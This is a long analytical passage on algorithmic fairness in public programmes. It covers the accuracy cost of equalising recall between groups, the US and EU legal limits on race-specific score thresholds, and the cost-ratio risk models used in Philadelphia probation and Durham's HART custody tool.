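The loss of precision depends on who is near the threshold. Suppose that in each of two groups, 60% of the people at the threshold are in need, and that this chance rises by half a percentage point with each rank above the threshold and falls by the same amount with each rank below it. Moving one place on the list from one group to the other barely lowers precision, because the person removed and the person added are about equally likely to be in need. By the 20th move, the person removed has a 70% chance of being in need and the person added has a 50% chance. The difference averages ten points over the 20 moves, so the list includes two fewer people in need.

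Moving 40 places would cost eight. If the chance changes by $s_A$ and $s_B$ per place in the two groups, the loss from moving $m$ places is roughly

$$\text{correct picks lost} = \tfrac{1}{2}(s_A + s_B)\,m^2$$

so moving twice as many places costs four times as much. This assumes that scores are calibrated and that chances change steadily down the ranking. Small corrections are cheap under these assumptions, and the cost rises quickly if the groups' rankings are steep or if officials need to move many places.

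Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani suggest that short lists helped limit the loss of precision in their four settings. Near the top of a ranking, many people in need are just above or just below the threshold, so moving a few places between groups can close a large gap in recall. Further down, each extra place adds less to a group's recall, so closing the same gap takes more moves. They expect a larger loss of precision in programmes with more resources, although they didn't find one when they tested longer lists in Johnson County.

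They also expect equal recall to reduce precision more when the model predicts much better for one group than for another. Staff then have to go far down the list for the poorly ranked group to find enough people in need, and they select many people who are not in need along the way. Bachmat and Livni Navon proved that the loss of precision has no upper limit in this case. Both explanations are hypotheses that the experiment did not test.

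Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, proved that when an agency serves people strictly in order of priority, the ratio between two groups' chances of getting a place can grow without limit as places become scarcer. A programme with very few places may therefore have a very large relative gap but lose little precision by closing it.

### Correct picks and people helped

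The four-setting study takes the labels as given, although jail bookings, like new court cases in Los Angeles, depend partly on whom the police arrest. The San Jose label has a similar weakness, because a violation enters the records only after an inspector finds it.

The study also measures predictions and doesn't follow anyone after they receive a service. Johnson County later filled part of this gap with a trial, which Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues (2025) describe in *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach*. The trial randomly assigned people to extra outreach from the mental health team or to the county's existing services, then compared the two groups at high, medium and low predicted risk.

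Among people at highest risk, 16% of the comparison group used the county's mental health services in the following year, and outreach raised this by 10.8 percentage points. In the same comparison group, 51% returned to jail. Outreach lowered this by an estimated 3.7 points, but the standard error was 4.5 points, so the true effect could easily be zero. Among people at lower risk, the effects on arrests and jail were small and inconsistent.

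If outreach leads about one extra person in nine to use a service, losing a few correct picks out of 500 to equalize recall matters less than whether outreach works equally well for Black and white people. The trial report doesn't include effects by race.

They found that the model's ranking was about equally good for each racial group near the top but noticeably worse for Black people in the middle and lower ranges. If the county had found that outreach worked best for people at medium risk and had given them its places instead, equalizing recall would probably have reduced precision more.

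### The failures in Bristol

In *Failing on Bias Mitigation*, Bo, Hu and colleagues (2026) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion using data from Bristol City Council in England. They trained models to predict the rate of different types of crime in the city's 34 wards, the areas that elect councillors. Their 2,481 records combined crime figures with information on jobs, schools, youth offending, race and religion. They trained the models on data from 2016 to 2021 and tested them on data from 2022, then repeated the process with a random split that mixed all the years.

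For each racial or religious group, they divided the wards into those where the group's share of the population was high and those where it was low. They called a model unfair if its average error was much larger in one set than in the other. They then tried four remedies that change the training data or its influence: repeating records from the smaller set of wards, reweighting (which Amsterdam also used on its welfare model), blending existing records into artificial ones, and adding random noise.

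A remedy counted as effective if it cut the gap in errors by more than 25%. The main results cover four groups, four types of model and four remedies, or 64 combinations for each way of splitting the data. Only three combinations were effective when the models predicted 2022, and six with the random split. Some remedies widened the gap. For wards with a high or low share of Chinese residents, reweighting increased one model's gap from 14.5 to 20.3 crimes per 1,000 people, while blending records reduced it to 9.8.

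Bo and colleagues blame the data, in which 58% of the features shifted significantly between 2016 and 2022. The rules for free school meals changed in 2018, and crime fell during the pandemic lockdowns. The figures on race and religion came from the 2021 census, so they couldn't show how each ward's population changed from year to year. Removing race and religion from the training data left many of the gaps almost unchanged, since school and employment figures contain much of the same information.

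A second explanation is the small number of wards. Chinese residents make up 1.2% of Bristol's population but 7.6% of Central ward's. Because the dividing line lay halfway between the highest and lowest shares, the "high" set may have contained only one or a few wards. The gap could then mostly reflect how hard it is to predict crime in the city centre, which repeating or reweighting would not solve.

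The Bristol result is compatible with the one from Johnson County. The Bristol models predict a crime rate for every ward, so there is no list to fill, and the study measures neither recall nor precision. It also didn't test separate thresholds. The two teams largely agree on the methods they both tested, and both found that changing the training data is an unreliable way to make a model fairer.

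But shifting data could also stop a division of places from equalizing recall, because staff set the group sizes using past outcomes. All the test periods in the four-setting study ended by April 2019. Jail bookings in Johnson County then fell by about 40% during the pandemic. If they fell more for one group than another, the old group sizes would no longer have given equal recall.

### Evidence from a college and an employment service

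Two other recent studies test fairness methods on government data. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario, Canada. The college buys software that predicts which students will not complete their programmes, and it can't change the software's model. The researchers built a replica and tried six ways of adjusting its predictions without changing the model itself.

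One method set a separate threshold for each group so that about half of its students would be flagged for support, although the college's advisers could handle only 8% to 25% of students. Recall rose from 44% to 88% for women and from 59% to 88% for men. Going by the rates the researchers report, precision fell from about 78% to 37% for women and from 79% to 52% for men. Much of this drop came from making the list almost three times as long, so it is a poor guide to how much precision would fall if recall were equalized with a fixed number of places.

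Another method lowered recall for international students, the group whose at-risk students the model already missed more often. Before the adjustment, the model flagged 44% of the international students who would not complete their programmes and 56% of the domestic ones. Afterwards it flagged only 23% of the international students, while the domestic figure did not change. The software had treated the smaller group as disadvantaged and a prediction of success as a favourable outcome, so it predicted success for more international students, which took them off the advisers' lists. Someone who knew what a flag meant at the college could have prevented this.

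The second study, *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025), used Swiss records to assign unemployed people to training and other programmes. It measured the effect of fairness constraints on people's estimated chances of finding work, which is closer to what an employment service cares about. The constraints reduced the average chance only slightly, but some types of unemployed people gained and others lost. These changes were mostly among people with weaker ties to the labour market.

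Both studies used past records to simulate what an agency might do. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that little evidence exists yet on how such systems behave once staff use them. A caseworker can undo an equal division of places by skipping names on the list, and none of these tests would detect it.

### Estimating the price in a new programme

An official planning an assistive programme with few places has good reason to doubt a general claim that equity greatly reduces accuracy. The evidence that the loss is small comes mainly from one research team, which chose the settings from its own work, so other agencies may see different results. If the agency has several years of records, the data scientists can draw up the list for a past year with and without adjusting for equal recall, using only what was known at the time, and count the correct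 picks on each.

Data scientists should measure how equal recall affects precision for more than one year. If precision moves by five points from year to year and equal recall lowers it by one, the loss is too small to measure well and is a weak reason to reject equal recall. If the loss is large, the official should ask how the data scientists tried to achieve equal recall. A large loss from searching for a fairer model or reweighting the training data may disappear when they divide the places among groups directly.

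If equal recall still lowers precision a lot, the most likely cause is that the model ranks people in one group much less accurately than those in the other. The agency may be able to fix this by collecting better records on that group, which would also find more people in need. Until then, officials have to decide how much precision they would give up for equal recall. Expressing the loss as a number of people makes this easier. On a list of 500, losing one percentage point of precision means that five fewer people in need get a place.

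A programme with no usable records can't make this estimate in advance. It could start with a provisional division of places and make the estimate after the first year, using a comparison group, as in Johnson County, so that the programme's own effects don't distort the result.

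## Legal limits on using race to set score thresholds

Dividing a list's places between groups was the only approach that narrowed the gap in recall in all four settings that Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani tested. If the groups are neighbourhoods or income bands, a US agency can usually do this with little legal risk. If the groups are racial, as in Los Angeles, the data scientists are proposing a different score threshold for each race. The agency's attorney then has to decide whether this is unlawful treatment by race or a lawful way to avoid unequal effects.

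Suppose groups A and B in the invented programme are racial groups. If staff give A 60 places and B 40 to equalise recall, the person ranked 61st in A loses her place to people in B with lower scores, and she can say she lost it because of her race. If staff instead allocate places by score alone, people in need in B can also complain, because B's recall is half of A's.

The woman in A alleges disparate treatment, which means treating someone less favourably because of a trait such as race. The people in B allege disparate impact, which means using a practice that is neutral on its face but disadvantages one group much more than others without a good enough reason.

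Complaints about deliberate discrimination have broader legal support than complaints about unequal effects. The Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution binds every public body but covers only deliberate discrimination. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which governs employment, covers both. Title VI of the same Act governs programmes that receive federal money. Its text covers only deliberate discrimination, but for decades federal regulations extended it to unequal effects.

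When a government sorts individuals by race, courts apply strict scrutiny, whichever race benefits. The government must show that its use of race is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually fails. In Los Angeles, the model's original recall was similar for Black and white people and lower for Hispanic people. Equalising recall within 150 places put more Hispanic people and fewer Black people on the list, so the person with a disparate-treatment claim could well have been Black.

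### The firefighters' exams in New Haven

Attorneys worry most about *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), which the US Supreme Court decided by five votes to four. In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. On the lieutenant exam, 58% of white candidates passed, compared with 32% of Black candidates and 20% of Hispanic candidates. The ten people eligible for the eight vacancies were all white. The city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit, so it threw out both exams' results and promoted nobody. White and Hispanic candidates who had done well then sued.

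The Court held that New Haven, despite its good intentions, had violated Title VII by rejecting the exam results because of the race of the highest scorers. An employer may reject results for that reason only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. A large gap in pass rates is not enough, because an employer can defend an exam that is relevant to the job unless it has refused an equally valid alternative with less unequal effects. Title VII also forbids employers to adjust test scores by race, and the Court reasoned that a city therefore can't discard an exam for racial reasons either.

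This seems very similar to what happens when data scientists produce a ranking, officials look at its racial make-up, and the team then changes who gets selected. Rodolfa and colleagues acknowledge that the computer scientist Joshua Kroll and co-authors have suggested *Ricci* might prohibit such adjustments. A gap in recall, like a gap in pass rates, is only a statistical disparity.

Other scholars, including the law professors Jason Bent and Pauline Kim, read *Ricci* more narrowly. Kim explains in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that the Court protected the candidates' expectation that the exams would decide who was promoted. The city had told them so, and they had spent months studying, some at considerable expense. Rodolfa and colleagues summarise the narrower reading as saying that the harm was in undoing a benefit the city had already awarded, which slightly overstates it, since New Haven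 had not promoted anyone. The Court also said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of all races have a fair opportunity.

On this reading, Los Angeles was in a better position than New Haven. Nobody had studied for a place on the list or knew that it existed, and the team used old outcomes to work out group sizes for future lists. An agency that told people they had been selected and then rearranged the list by race would be in a position much closer to New Haven's.

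But *Ricci* is not the main obstacle for a programme like this one, because it interprets an employment statute and the prosecutor's list is for social services. The Court expressly declined to say whether New Haven had also violated the Constitution, which does apply to the Los Angeles list.

### Which methods sort people by race

Scholars who want to defend race-aware models disagree about where to begin. Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, argue that courts will probably see fairness adjustments as a form of affirmative action, which carries serious risks under the Equal Protection Clause. Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, finds it unclear whether an employer may use race in a model to counteract the disparate impact the model would otherwise have. Kim argues that both articles wrongly assume that any use of race in building a model needs a special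 justification.

Kim argues that governments may take race into account as long as they don't classify individuals by it. The census collects racial data, and health departments have used such data to decide where to put vaccine clinics. The programmes that the Supreme Court has struck down applied individuals' race mechanically and consistently favoured one group. So whether a fairness method is legal depends on how it uses race. The table shows Kim's views alongside the results from the four programmes.

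| Method | Kim's view | Result in the four programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Repair or add records on one group | Lawful | Not tested |
| Choose a less biased label | Lawful | Not tested |
| Repeat training examples from a small group | Lawful | Unreliable |
| Penalise unequal results automatically during training | Uncertain | Unreliable |
| Set thresholds by race to reach a numerical goal | Likely to face strict scrutiny | Narrowed the gap in all four |
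| Select the same share of each racial group | Probably unlawful | Not tested |

The most effective method is one of the hardest to defend legally, even for a scholar who thinks the law allows many race-aware models.

Once the team has calculated how to equalise recall, each racial group has a fixed number of places, and staff fill them by race. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a medical school's admissions programme that reserved 16 of 100 places for disadvantaged minority applicants. A judge would probably notice the resemblance, even though numbers derived from recall would look better than a preset 16. An attorney could point out that equal recall allocates places by each group's need, whereas selecting the same share of each group allocates them by population.

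Kim's most original argument also doesn't help much to defend separate thresholds. Kim argues that when designers take race into account while building a complex model, a rejected applicant can't easily show that race made the difference, because there was never one correct model that would have selected her. But separate thresholds are applied to one model and one ranking, so in the invented programme, anyone with the scores could name the 20 people in A who lost their places.

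A longer list does not solve the problem either. Nobody would have lost a place under the longer lists proposed in Los Angeles, but staff would have filled the extra places by race and might have passed over the person with the 151st highest score for someone in another group with a lower score.

The methods at the top of the table are legally safer, and they sometimes remove the cause of the gap. Kim describes software that chose patients for extra medical care by predicting the cost of their care. Black patients tend to receive less care than equally sick white patients, so they had to be sicker to get the same score. When researchers trained the model to predict chronic conditions instead, it was about as accurate and the racial gap shrank substantially. In Los Angeles, record matching would have been an obvious thing to check. If matching errors were more common among Hispanic people,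 better matching could have raised their recall without using race to choose individuals. Nobody has reported whether matching errors were part of the cause.

### Strict scrutiny after the Harvard ruling

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, making racial classifications harder to justify. The majority found that aims such as training future leaders were too vague for a court to measure, that the racial categories were crude, and that the programmes had no logical end. Because places were limited, favouring some applicants necessarily disadvantaged others. The Court named very few interests that could justify treating people differently by race, one of which was remedying specific, identified discrimination that had broken the law.

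An assistive programme with a fixed list has the same shortage of places. Its defenders could at least argue that equal recall is measurable, and that the adjustment would end automatically once the model finds people in need equally well in every group. But a numerical target for each race also looks like racial balancing, which the Court has repeatedly rejected. No one has brought such a case, so these arguments are predictions, and the outcome could depend on details such as the size of the gap and whether the agency had tried anything else first.

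The most promising justification would be the agency's own past discrimination. Ho and Xiang recommend it, drawing on older cases about government contracts, and encourage data scientists to measure how much a particular agency's discrimination contributed to today's disparities. Kim thinks this would rarely work. Unequal outcomes don't prove that officials intended to discriminate, and an agency that gathers proof of its own intent creates evidence that could be used to sue it. A city attorney's office seems unlikely to volunteer to do this, since it also defends the city in court.

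The closest decision may be *Vitolo v. Guzman*, which concerned a federal relief fund for restaurants. In 2021 the fund spent its first three weeks processing applications from priority groups, defined partly by race, while its money was running out. A federal appeals court held that the racial priority was probably unconstitutional. The fund did not use a predictive model, but it made some applicants wait longer because of their race for money that might run out before their turn, and separate score thresholds by race can have the same effect.

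Under settled law, racial classifications by government face strict scrutiny, and wanting to correct the effects of discrimination in society generally is not enough to pass it. Courts have not settled whether a group threshold in a predictive model counts as a racial classification. In 2022, Kim found no case law on race-aware model-building. Before the Harvard ruling, Kim expected the Court to limit its reasoning to universities, which would have left more room for government models than the Justice Department now thinks there is.

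### Choosing a fairer model instead

Rodolfa and colleagues argue that picking a fairer model and using one threshold for everyone, as an attorney might advise, makes the same trade as setting separate thresholds, but less visibly. Suppose an office has two models and chooses the less accurate one because its gap in recall is smaller. Someone whom the more accurate model would have put on the list now misses out. The office had better information about that person's risk and ignored it for the sake of equity, as it does when it sets separate thresholds.

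The argument is right about the consequences, and choosing another model can be a much worse trade-off, as it was at DonorsChoose. But courts probably wouldn't treat the two methods alike, because they consider how a decision uses race as well as who gets a place. With a single threshold, staff don't look at anyone's race when they draw up the list. Kim quotes Justice Anthony Kennedy's view, in a case about assigning pupils to schools, that officials may consider racial make-up when they choose school sites and draw attendance zones. Kennedy thought these measures were unlikely to need strict scrutiny, since they don't treat each student differently according to a racial label.

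A more recent case supports the same conclusion. A selective public school in Virginia dropped its entrance exam and reserved places for top pupils from each middle school, a change officials made with racial diversity in mind. A federal appeals court upheld the policy in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024. That refusal leaves the decision in place but doesn't show whether the justices agree with it.

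Even a single threshold is unconstitutional if officials adopted it in order to disadvantage a race. Changing a formula once the results are known is also legally risky. In *Ricci*, New Haven's written exam counted for 60% of the score and its oral exam for 40%, and the city's lawyers pointed out that other weights would have let it consider Black candidates. The Court saw no evidence that those weights would have been equally valid, and added that changing the weights could well have violated the ban on altering scores by race.

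Data scientists who compare the racial make-up of 40 models' lists and then choose among them are doing something similar. The office's legal position would be stronger if it agreed in advance how to weigh precision against the gap in recall, and chose a model using past data before selecting any real people. Its position would be strongest if the fairer model were also as accurate as the alternatives, because then nobody could say the office had given up accuracy to change the racial mix.

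Legal incentives can therefore lead an agency to equalise recall with a method that finds fewer people in need than another available method would. Rodolfa and colleagues make a good argument that this makes little sense as policy, but an attorney has to advise on the law as judges are likely to apply it.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Until recently, an attorney also had to consider the risk of doing nothing, because a federal agency could investigate a federally funded programme for disparate impact if it served one racial group much worse than another. That risk has mostly disappeared since April 2025, when President Trump signed the executive order *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025). The order made it federal policy to end disparate-impact liability wherever possible and told agencies to give its enforcement low priority.

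The Department of Justice (2025) repealed the disparate-impact provisions in its Title VI regulations on 10 December 2025, with immediate effect. The law firm Thompson Coburn noted in *DOJ Drops Disparate Impact Liability from Title VI* that the department did this without inviting public comment, using an exception for rules about grants and contracts. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) made the same change, effective 11 June 2026. The Education Department followed in July, as reported in ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026), and the health department had issued a final rule by October, according to KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026).

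The Department of Justice also repealed an affirmative action provision that allowed, and sometimes required, recipients of its funds to consider race to overcome unequal effects. Before the repeal, an attorney could have cited it to defend separate thresholds. The department now argues that disparate-impact liability pushes agencies to equalize results by treating racial groups differently, which it considers unconstitutional. If an agency uses federal money and allocates places by race, the department will probably call that intentional discrimination.

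For programmes outside employment and housing, setting separate thresholds by race now carries more legal risk than leaving a disparity in place. Since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), private individuals have been unable to sue under the Title VI disparate-impact regulations, so enforcement depended on federal agencies, which have now stopped it. A Hispanic defendant in Los Angeles who objected to low recall for his group would have to prove that the city intended it, while someone who lost a place because of a separate threshold could still sue for disparate treatment. An agency therefore has much less basis for arguing that it adjusted the list to avoid liability.

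But an executive order can't repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and it remains law even if federal agencies rarely enforce it. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act also allows disparate-impact claims, which matters for any agency that uses a model to allocate homes. Some states have their own disparate-impact laws, and the executive order instructed the Attorney General to examine whether federal law overrides them.

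None of these changes prohibits an agency from measuring recall by race. Kim cites a case in which a court rejected a challenge to the census's racial questions because it distinguished collecting such data from using it to treat people differently. Le, writing for the Greenlining Institute, an advocacy group, argues that the Harvard ruling still allows agencies to use demographic data to test their systems for bias. An agency can therefore find out that its model misses twice as many people in one group as in another, but it has fewer legally safe ways to act on that finding.

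### Oregon's correction by race

Oregon's child-welfare agency adopted race-specific corrections to its screening tool and later dropped the tool, without a court deciding whether the corrections were lawful. From 2018, the tool gave staff on the state's child-abuse hotline a computer-generated risk score to help them decide whether to send an investigator.

In 2020, two of the agency's statisticians, Jordan Purdy and Brian Glass, published a detailed account of such a correction to a companion model, which predicted whether children who returned home from foster care would be able to stay there. They judged the uncorrected model plainly unfair and gave each group its own threshold. They found the thresholds with a search that rewarded accuracy and applied a penalty when the groups differed on the chosen fairness measure. Increasing the penalty narrows the gap but usually lowers accuracy,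 so officials can see how much accuracy they would lose by narrowing it further. The procedure can equalise any of several error rates, and someone still has to choose which one and how heavy the penalty should be.

A hotline doesn't have a fixed number of places, which changes the legal argument. Raising the threshold for Black families would spare some of them an investigation without adding investigations of white families. Kim makes a similar point about criminal justice, where punishment is not a scarce good for which groups compete. But separate thresholds would still classify people by race. If the threshold were 14 for white families and 16 for Black families, a white family with a score of 15 would be investigated and a Black family with the same score would not. The white family could reasonably ask for a justification.

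The agency told its staff in May 2022 that the hotline would stop using the tool at the end of June. *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023) says that the agency did so after concerns that the tool could disproportionately affect Black families. The agency also said that the algorithm would not fit its new screening process, in which staff work through a standard set of questions. Neither explanation mentions a legal challenge to the corrections. Oregon's statisticians had worked on racial fairness in more detail than most agencies do, but concerns about race remained.

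### Sensitive data in the European Union

European agencies usually face an earlier problem because many hold no records of race. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, prohibits the use of data on racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and several other sensitive traits unless a specific exception applies. An agency that wants to compare recall between ethnic groups must first find a legal basis for using data on people's ethnicity. Nationality is not one of the listed traits, which is one reason an agency might use it as a substitute, as Amsterdam did.

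Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, allows developers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include many that are used to decide on public benefits. Developers must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They also have to restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from other parties, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

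Under the original Act, these rules were to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for the kinds of system that public agencies tend to use, and extending the permission to other AI systems. An agency planning a bias check needs to confirm which date governs its system, because until that date it has to rely on the exceptions in data protection law.

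An agency that is allowed to use ethnic data to correct bias might still not be allowed to apply a different threshold to each ethnic group. EU equality law prohibits direct discrimination by racial or ethnic origin in areas such as employment, education and social protection, but it lets member states adopt measures to compensate for disadvantage. In cases about women in public employment, the EU's Court of Justice rejected a rule that gave equally qualified women automatic priority, and later accepted one that let an individual man's circumstances override the preference. A fixed threshold for each group doesn't allow for individual circumstances in this way. A European data scientist might therefore be clearly authorized to measure a gap between groups and retrain the model, but still need a lawyer's advice before setting a separate threshold for each group.

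## Officials set the price of errors: probation in Philadelphia and custody in Durham

In Los Angeles, officials chose how to distribute a model's errors between groups. Officials can also say how much worse one kind of error is than the other, and data scientists can train a model accordingly. Officials usually state how many false alarms they would accept to avoid missing one serious offence, which is called a cost ratio. Philadelphia's Adult Probation and Parole Department began working this way in the 2000s, and Durham Constabulary, an English police force, followed in the 2010s.

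### Ten false alarms for one missed offence

In 2005 Philadelphia's probation department asked criminologists at the University of Pennsylvania for help. The department supervised about 50,000 people, with 150 to 200 for each officer. Most of them saw their officer once a month for 10 to 15 minutes, however dangerous they were. The department's leaders wanted officers to spend more of their time on the people most likely to commit serious violence.

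The first model predicted who would be charged with murder or attempted murder within two years. Richard Berk, a statistician at the university, and his colleagues talked to administrators about the errors it might make. The administrators thought that missing a future killer was very serious. False alarms worried them much less, because a person wrongly flagged would mainly get closer attention and more services, which might be a good idea anyway. When the researchers pressed them for a number, they agreed that a miss was about ten times as bad as a false alarm.

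Barnes and Hyatt (2012), in *Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending*, describe how the department then moved to a model for every new case. It had three classes:

- High risk: a charge for murder, attempted murder, aggravated assault, robbery or a sexual crime within two years.
- Moderate risk: charges for other offences only.
- Low risk: no new charges.

The leaders again gave a ratio of ten, which the team treated as a target of ten false positives for each false negative. The resulting model put far more people in the high-risk class than officers could supervise. About 1% of cases had led to a murder or attempted murder charge, but nearly 10% led to a serious offence under the new definition. Even if a model identified 80% of future serious offenders, ten false positives for each one it missed would put 27% of all cases in the high-risk class.

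The leaders had spent weeks studying staffing and decided they could handle about 15%, so they accepted a much lower ratio. Because of the same limit, the department did not count burglary as a serious offense or follow people for five years instead of two. Either change would have made the group of actual serious offenders too large.

### How a ratio changes who is flagged

Philadelphia's models were random forests, which combine the votes of hundreds of decision trees. Each tree is built from a random sample of past cases. A question, such as whether the person's first violent charge came before age 26, splits the cases into groups, and further questions split each group until all its cases have the same outcome or no question separates them further. The answers for a new case place it in one of the final groups, and the tree votes for the most common outcome in that group. The forest predicts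 the outcome with the most votes.

Rare outcomes seldom win such votes. Suppose a part of a tree contains 100 similar people, 20 of whom committed a serious offence. The tree votes "no", because the other 80 did not. If the data scientists draw serious offenders into the sample at five times the rate of other people, the same part contains the equivalent of 100 serious offenders and 80 others, and the tree votes "yes". Berk's team sampled this way for the murder model. The team could only roughly predict what errors a given sample would produce, so it worked by trial and error. Barnes and Hyatt estimate that the partnership built and discarded at least 30 forests.

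Seed (2009), in *The use of cost information when defining critical values*, gives a simpler rule that works with any model that estimates probabilities. If a miss costs $R$ times as much as a false alarm, officials should flag a person when the chance $p$ of a serious offence is high enough that $pR$ exceeds $1-p$. This gives

$$\text{score threshold} = \frac{1}{1+R}$$

In an invented group of 1,000 people starting probation, the model correctly gives 50 people a 40% chance of committing a serious offence, 100 a 20% chance, 200 a 10% chance and 650 a 6% chance. In all, 99 will commit one.

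| Cost ratio | Score threshold | People flagged | Correct flags | False alarms | Missed | False alarms per miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 33.3% | 50 | 20 | 30 | 79 | 0.4 |
| 5 to 1 | 16.7% | 150 | 40 | 110 | 59 | 1.9 |
| 10 to 1 | 9.1% | 350 | 60 | 290 | 39 | 7.4 |

A man with a 20% risk gets ordinary supervision at a ratio of 2 to 1 and intensive supervision at 5 to 1, although nothing about him has changed. At 10 to 1, the 200 people with a 10% risk also get intensive supervision, and 180 of them are false alarms.

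### Three versions of the Philadelphia model

The department used three models in turn. Barnes and Hyatt compared them on 15,088 cases from 2001, which the team had not used to build any of them:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of use | March 2009 | April 2010 | November 2011 |
| Number of predictors | 34 | 48 | 12 |
| Share classed as high risk | 12.0% | 13.5% | 14.9% |
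| False positives per false negative | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Recall for serious offences | 29.9% | 32.4% | 35.0% |
| Precision of the high-risk class | 22.3% | 21.5% | 20.9% |

The leaders let the high-risk class grow as they learned how much work it created for officers. A second high-risk forecast for the same person did not add to an officer's caseload, and nearly half of the high-risk group was in jail on any given day.

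Leaders also influenced the choice of predictors. They considered it politically necessary to include measures of juvenile offending, the seriousness of the current offence and past sexual offences, even though these added little accuracy.

Model C had an estimated recall of 61% and a precision of 38% on the data used to build it, much better than on the 2001 cases. Barnes and Hyatt point out that the 2001 group offended somewhat less. Another likely reason is that many people appeared in the building data more than once. The team tested each tree on cases it had not been trained on, but it could have been trained on another case involving the same person. Even in the 2001 cases, people in the high-risk class were about three times as likely as everyone else to commit a serious offence.

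To supervise some people more closely, the department had to supervise others less. New York had already let low-risk probationers report at kiosks, which took about four minutes, and arrests among them fell. But Barnes and colleagues noted that New York had no comparison group. In Philadelphia, they randomly assigned low-risk people to lighter or ordinary supervision and found that lighter supervision did not increase offending.

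The trial supports taking officers' time away from low-risk people, but it doesn't show that giving this time to high-risk people prevents serious crime. A separate trial on high-risk people was still running in 2012. By then the department was handling 28% more cases with 15% fewer staff than before it introduced forecasting.

### Durham's cautious and dangerous errors

Geoffrey Barnes later worked with Durham Constabulary on the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, or HART. *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018) describes it as an aid for custody officers, who decide what happens to people after arrest. Its three classes were much like Philadelphia's, but its list of serious offences also included firearms offences. The team built it from about 104,000 custody events between 2008 and 2012.

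The force wanted to find moderate-risk people for Checkpoint, a programme that let them avoid prosecution if they completed a rehabilitation plan. People classed as high risk were not eligible, so a false alarm in Durham could lead to a prosecution, whereas in Philadelphia it meant more appointments. Officers made the final decision, and they often had information that HART lacked, such as offences recorded by other forces.

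Durham called an error "cautious" if it overestimated someone's risk and "dangerous" if it underestimated it. The error it most wanted to avoid was classing someone as low risk who then committed a serious offence. Urwin (2016), in *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers*, tested HART for the force, where she worked, on 14,882 custody events from 2013:

| Measure | Estimate when built | Result for 2013 |
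|---|---|---|
| People placed in the correct class | 68.5% | 62.8% |
| Recall for serious offences | 72.6% | 52.8% |
| Precision of the high-risk class | 48.5% | 33.8% |
| Share of the low-risk class who committed a serious offence | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Cautious errors per dangerous error | 1.9 | 2.3 |

Urwin concluded that if officers followed the forecasts, the force could be 98% sure of avoiding the worst case, but that figure covers only the people classed as low risk. Of roughly 1,765 custody events followed by a serious offence, HART classed only 108 as low risk, the error the force feared most. It classed 931 as high risk and about 726, or 41%, as moderate risk, the class that Checkpoint was for.

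### The dispute over postcodes

HART's predictors included the first part of a suspect's postcode. According to Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police*, the force also bought postcode profiles with labels such as "Asian Heritage" and "Crowded Kaleidoscope" from the data company Experian. Fair Trials, which campaigns against predictive policing, called the profiles racist.

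HART's developers had warned in 2017 that postcodes could create a feedback loop. If police patrolled high-risk postcodes more heavily, they would make more arrests there, and the next version of the model would be trained on those arrests. Privacy International's *Durham Constabulary experiments with predictive policing* reported that the force was removing some of the postcode data.

HART's forecasts went to custody officers, so this loop would arise only if the force also used them to direct patrols. But removing postcodes would not have removed the influence of past policing, because HART also counted the intelligence records that police held on a suspect, whatever their quality. Suspects in the high-risk class had an average of 71 such records, compared with fewer than two in the low-risk class.

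Philadelphia had a similar problem. None of the models it put into use included race, but Model C used zip codes and classified more than a quarter of new cases from one West Philadelphia zip code as high risk.

### Does the ratio record a judgement or a staffing limit?

Seed argued that Berk's team had misused the ten-to-one ratio. On the test data, the murder model missed 198 people and raised 2,193 false alarms. If a miss counts as ten false alarms, those errors are equivalent to 4,173 false alarms. Flagging nobody would have missed 348 people, equivalent to 3,480 false alarms, so by its own ratio the department would have been better off without the model. According to Seed, this happened because the team had aimed for ten false alarms per miss overall, when it should have weighed the harm of a miss against the harm of a false alarm for each person.

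The same question applies to Model C. On the data used to build it, the model had 2.6 false positives for each false negative, which Barnes and Hyatt call the final cost ratio. On the 2001 cases, it made 472 correct high-risk forecasts and 1,781 false ones, or 3.8 false positives for each correct forecast. If leaders thought a missed offence was only 2.6 times as bad as a false positive, they should have flagged nobody, but at their original figure of ten the model was well worth using.

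The 2.6 ratio therefore seems to reflect the department's capacity for supervision more than its leaders' view of how serious a missed offence was. In the invented example, a staffing limit of 150 people produces the same list for any cost ratio between four and nine, so officials could disagree about the ratio within that range without changing who is on the list.

These calculations also assume that flagging a future offender prevents the offence. If intensive supervision prevented only one in five, a missed offence would have to be about 19 times as bad as a false alarm for Model C's list to be worthwhile.

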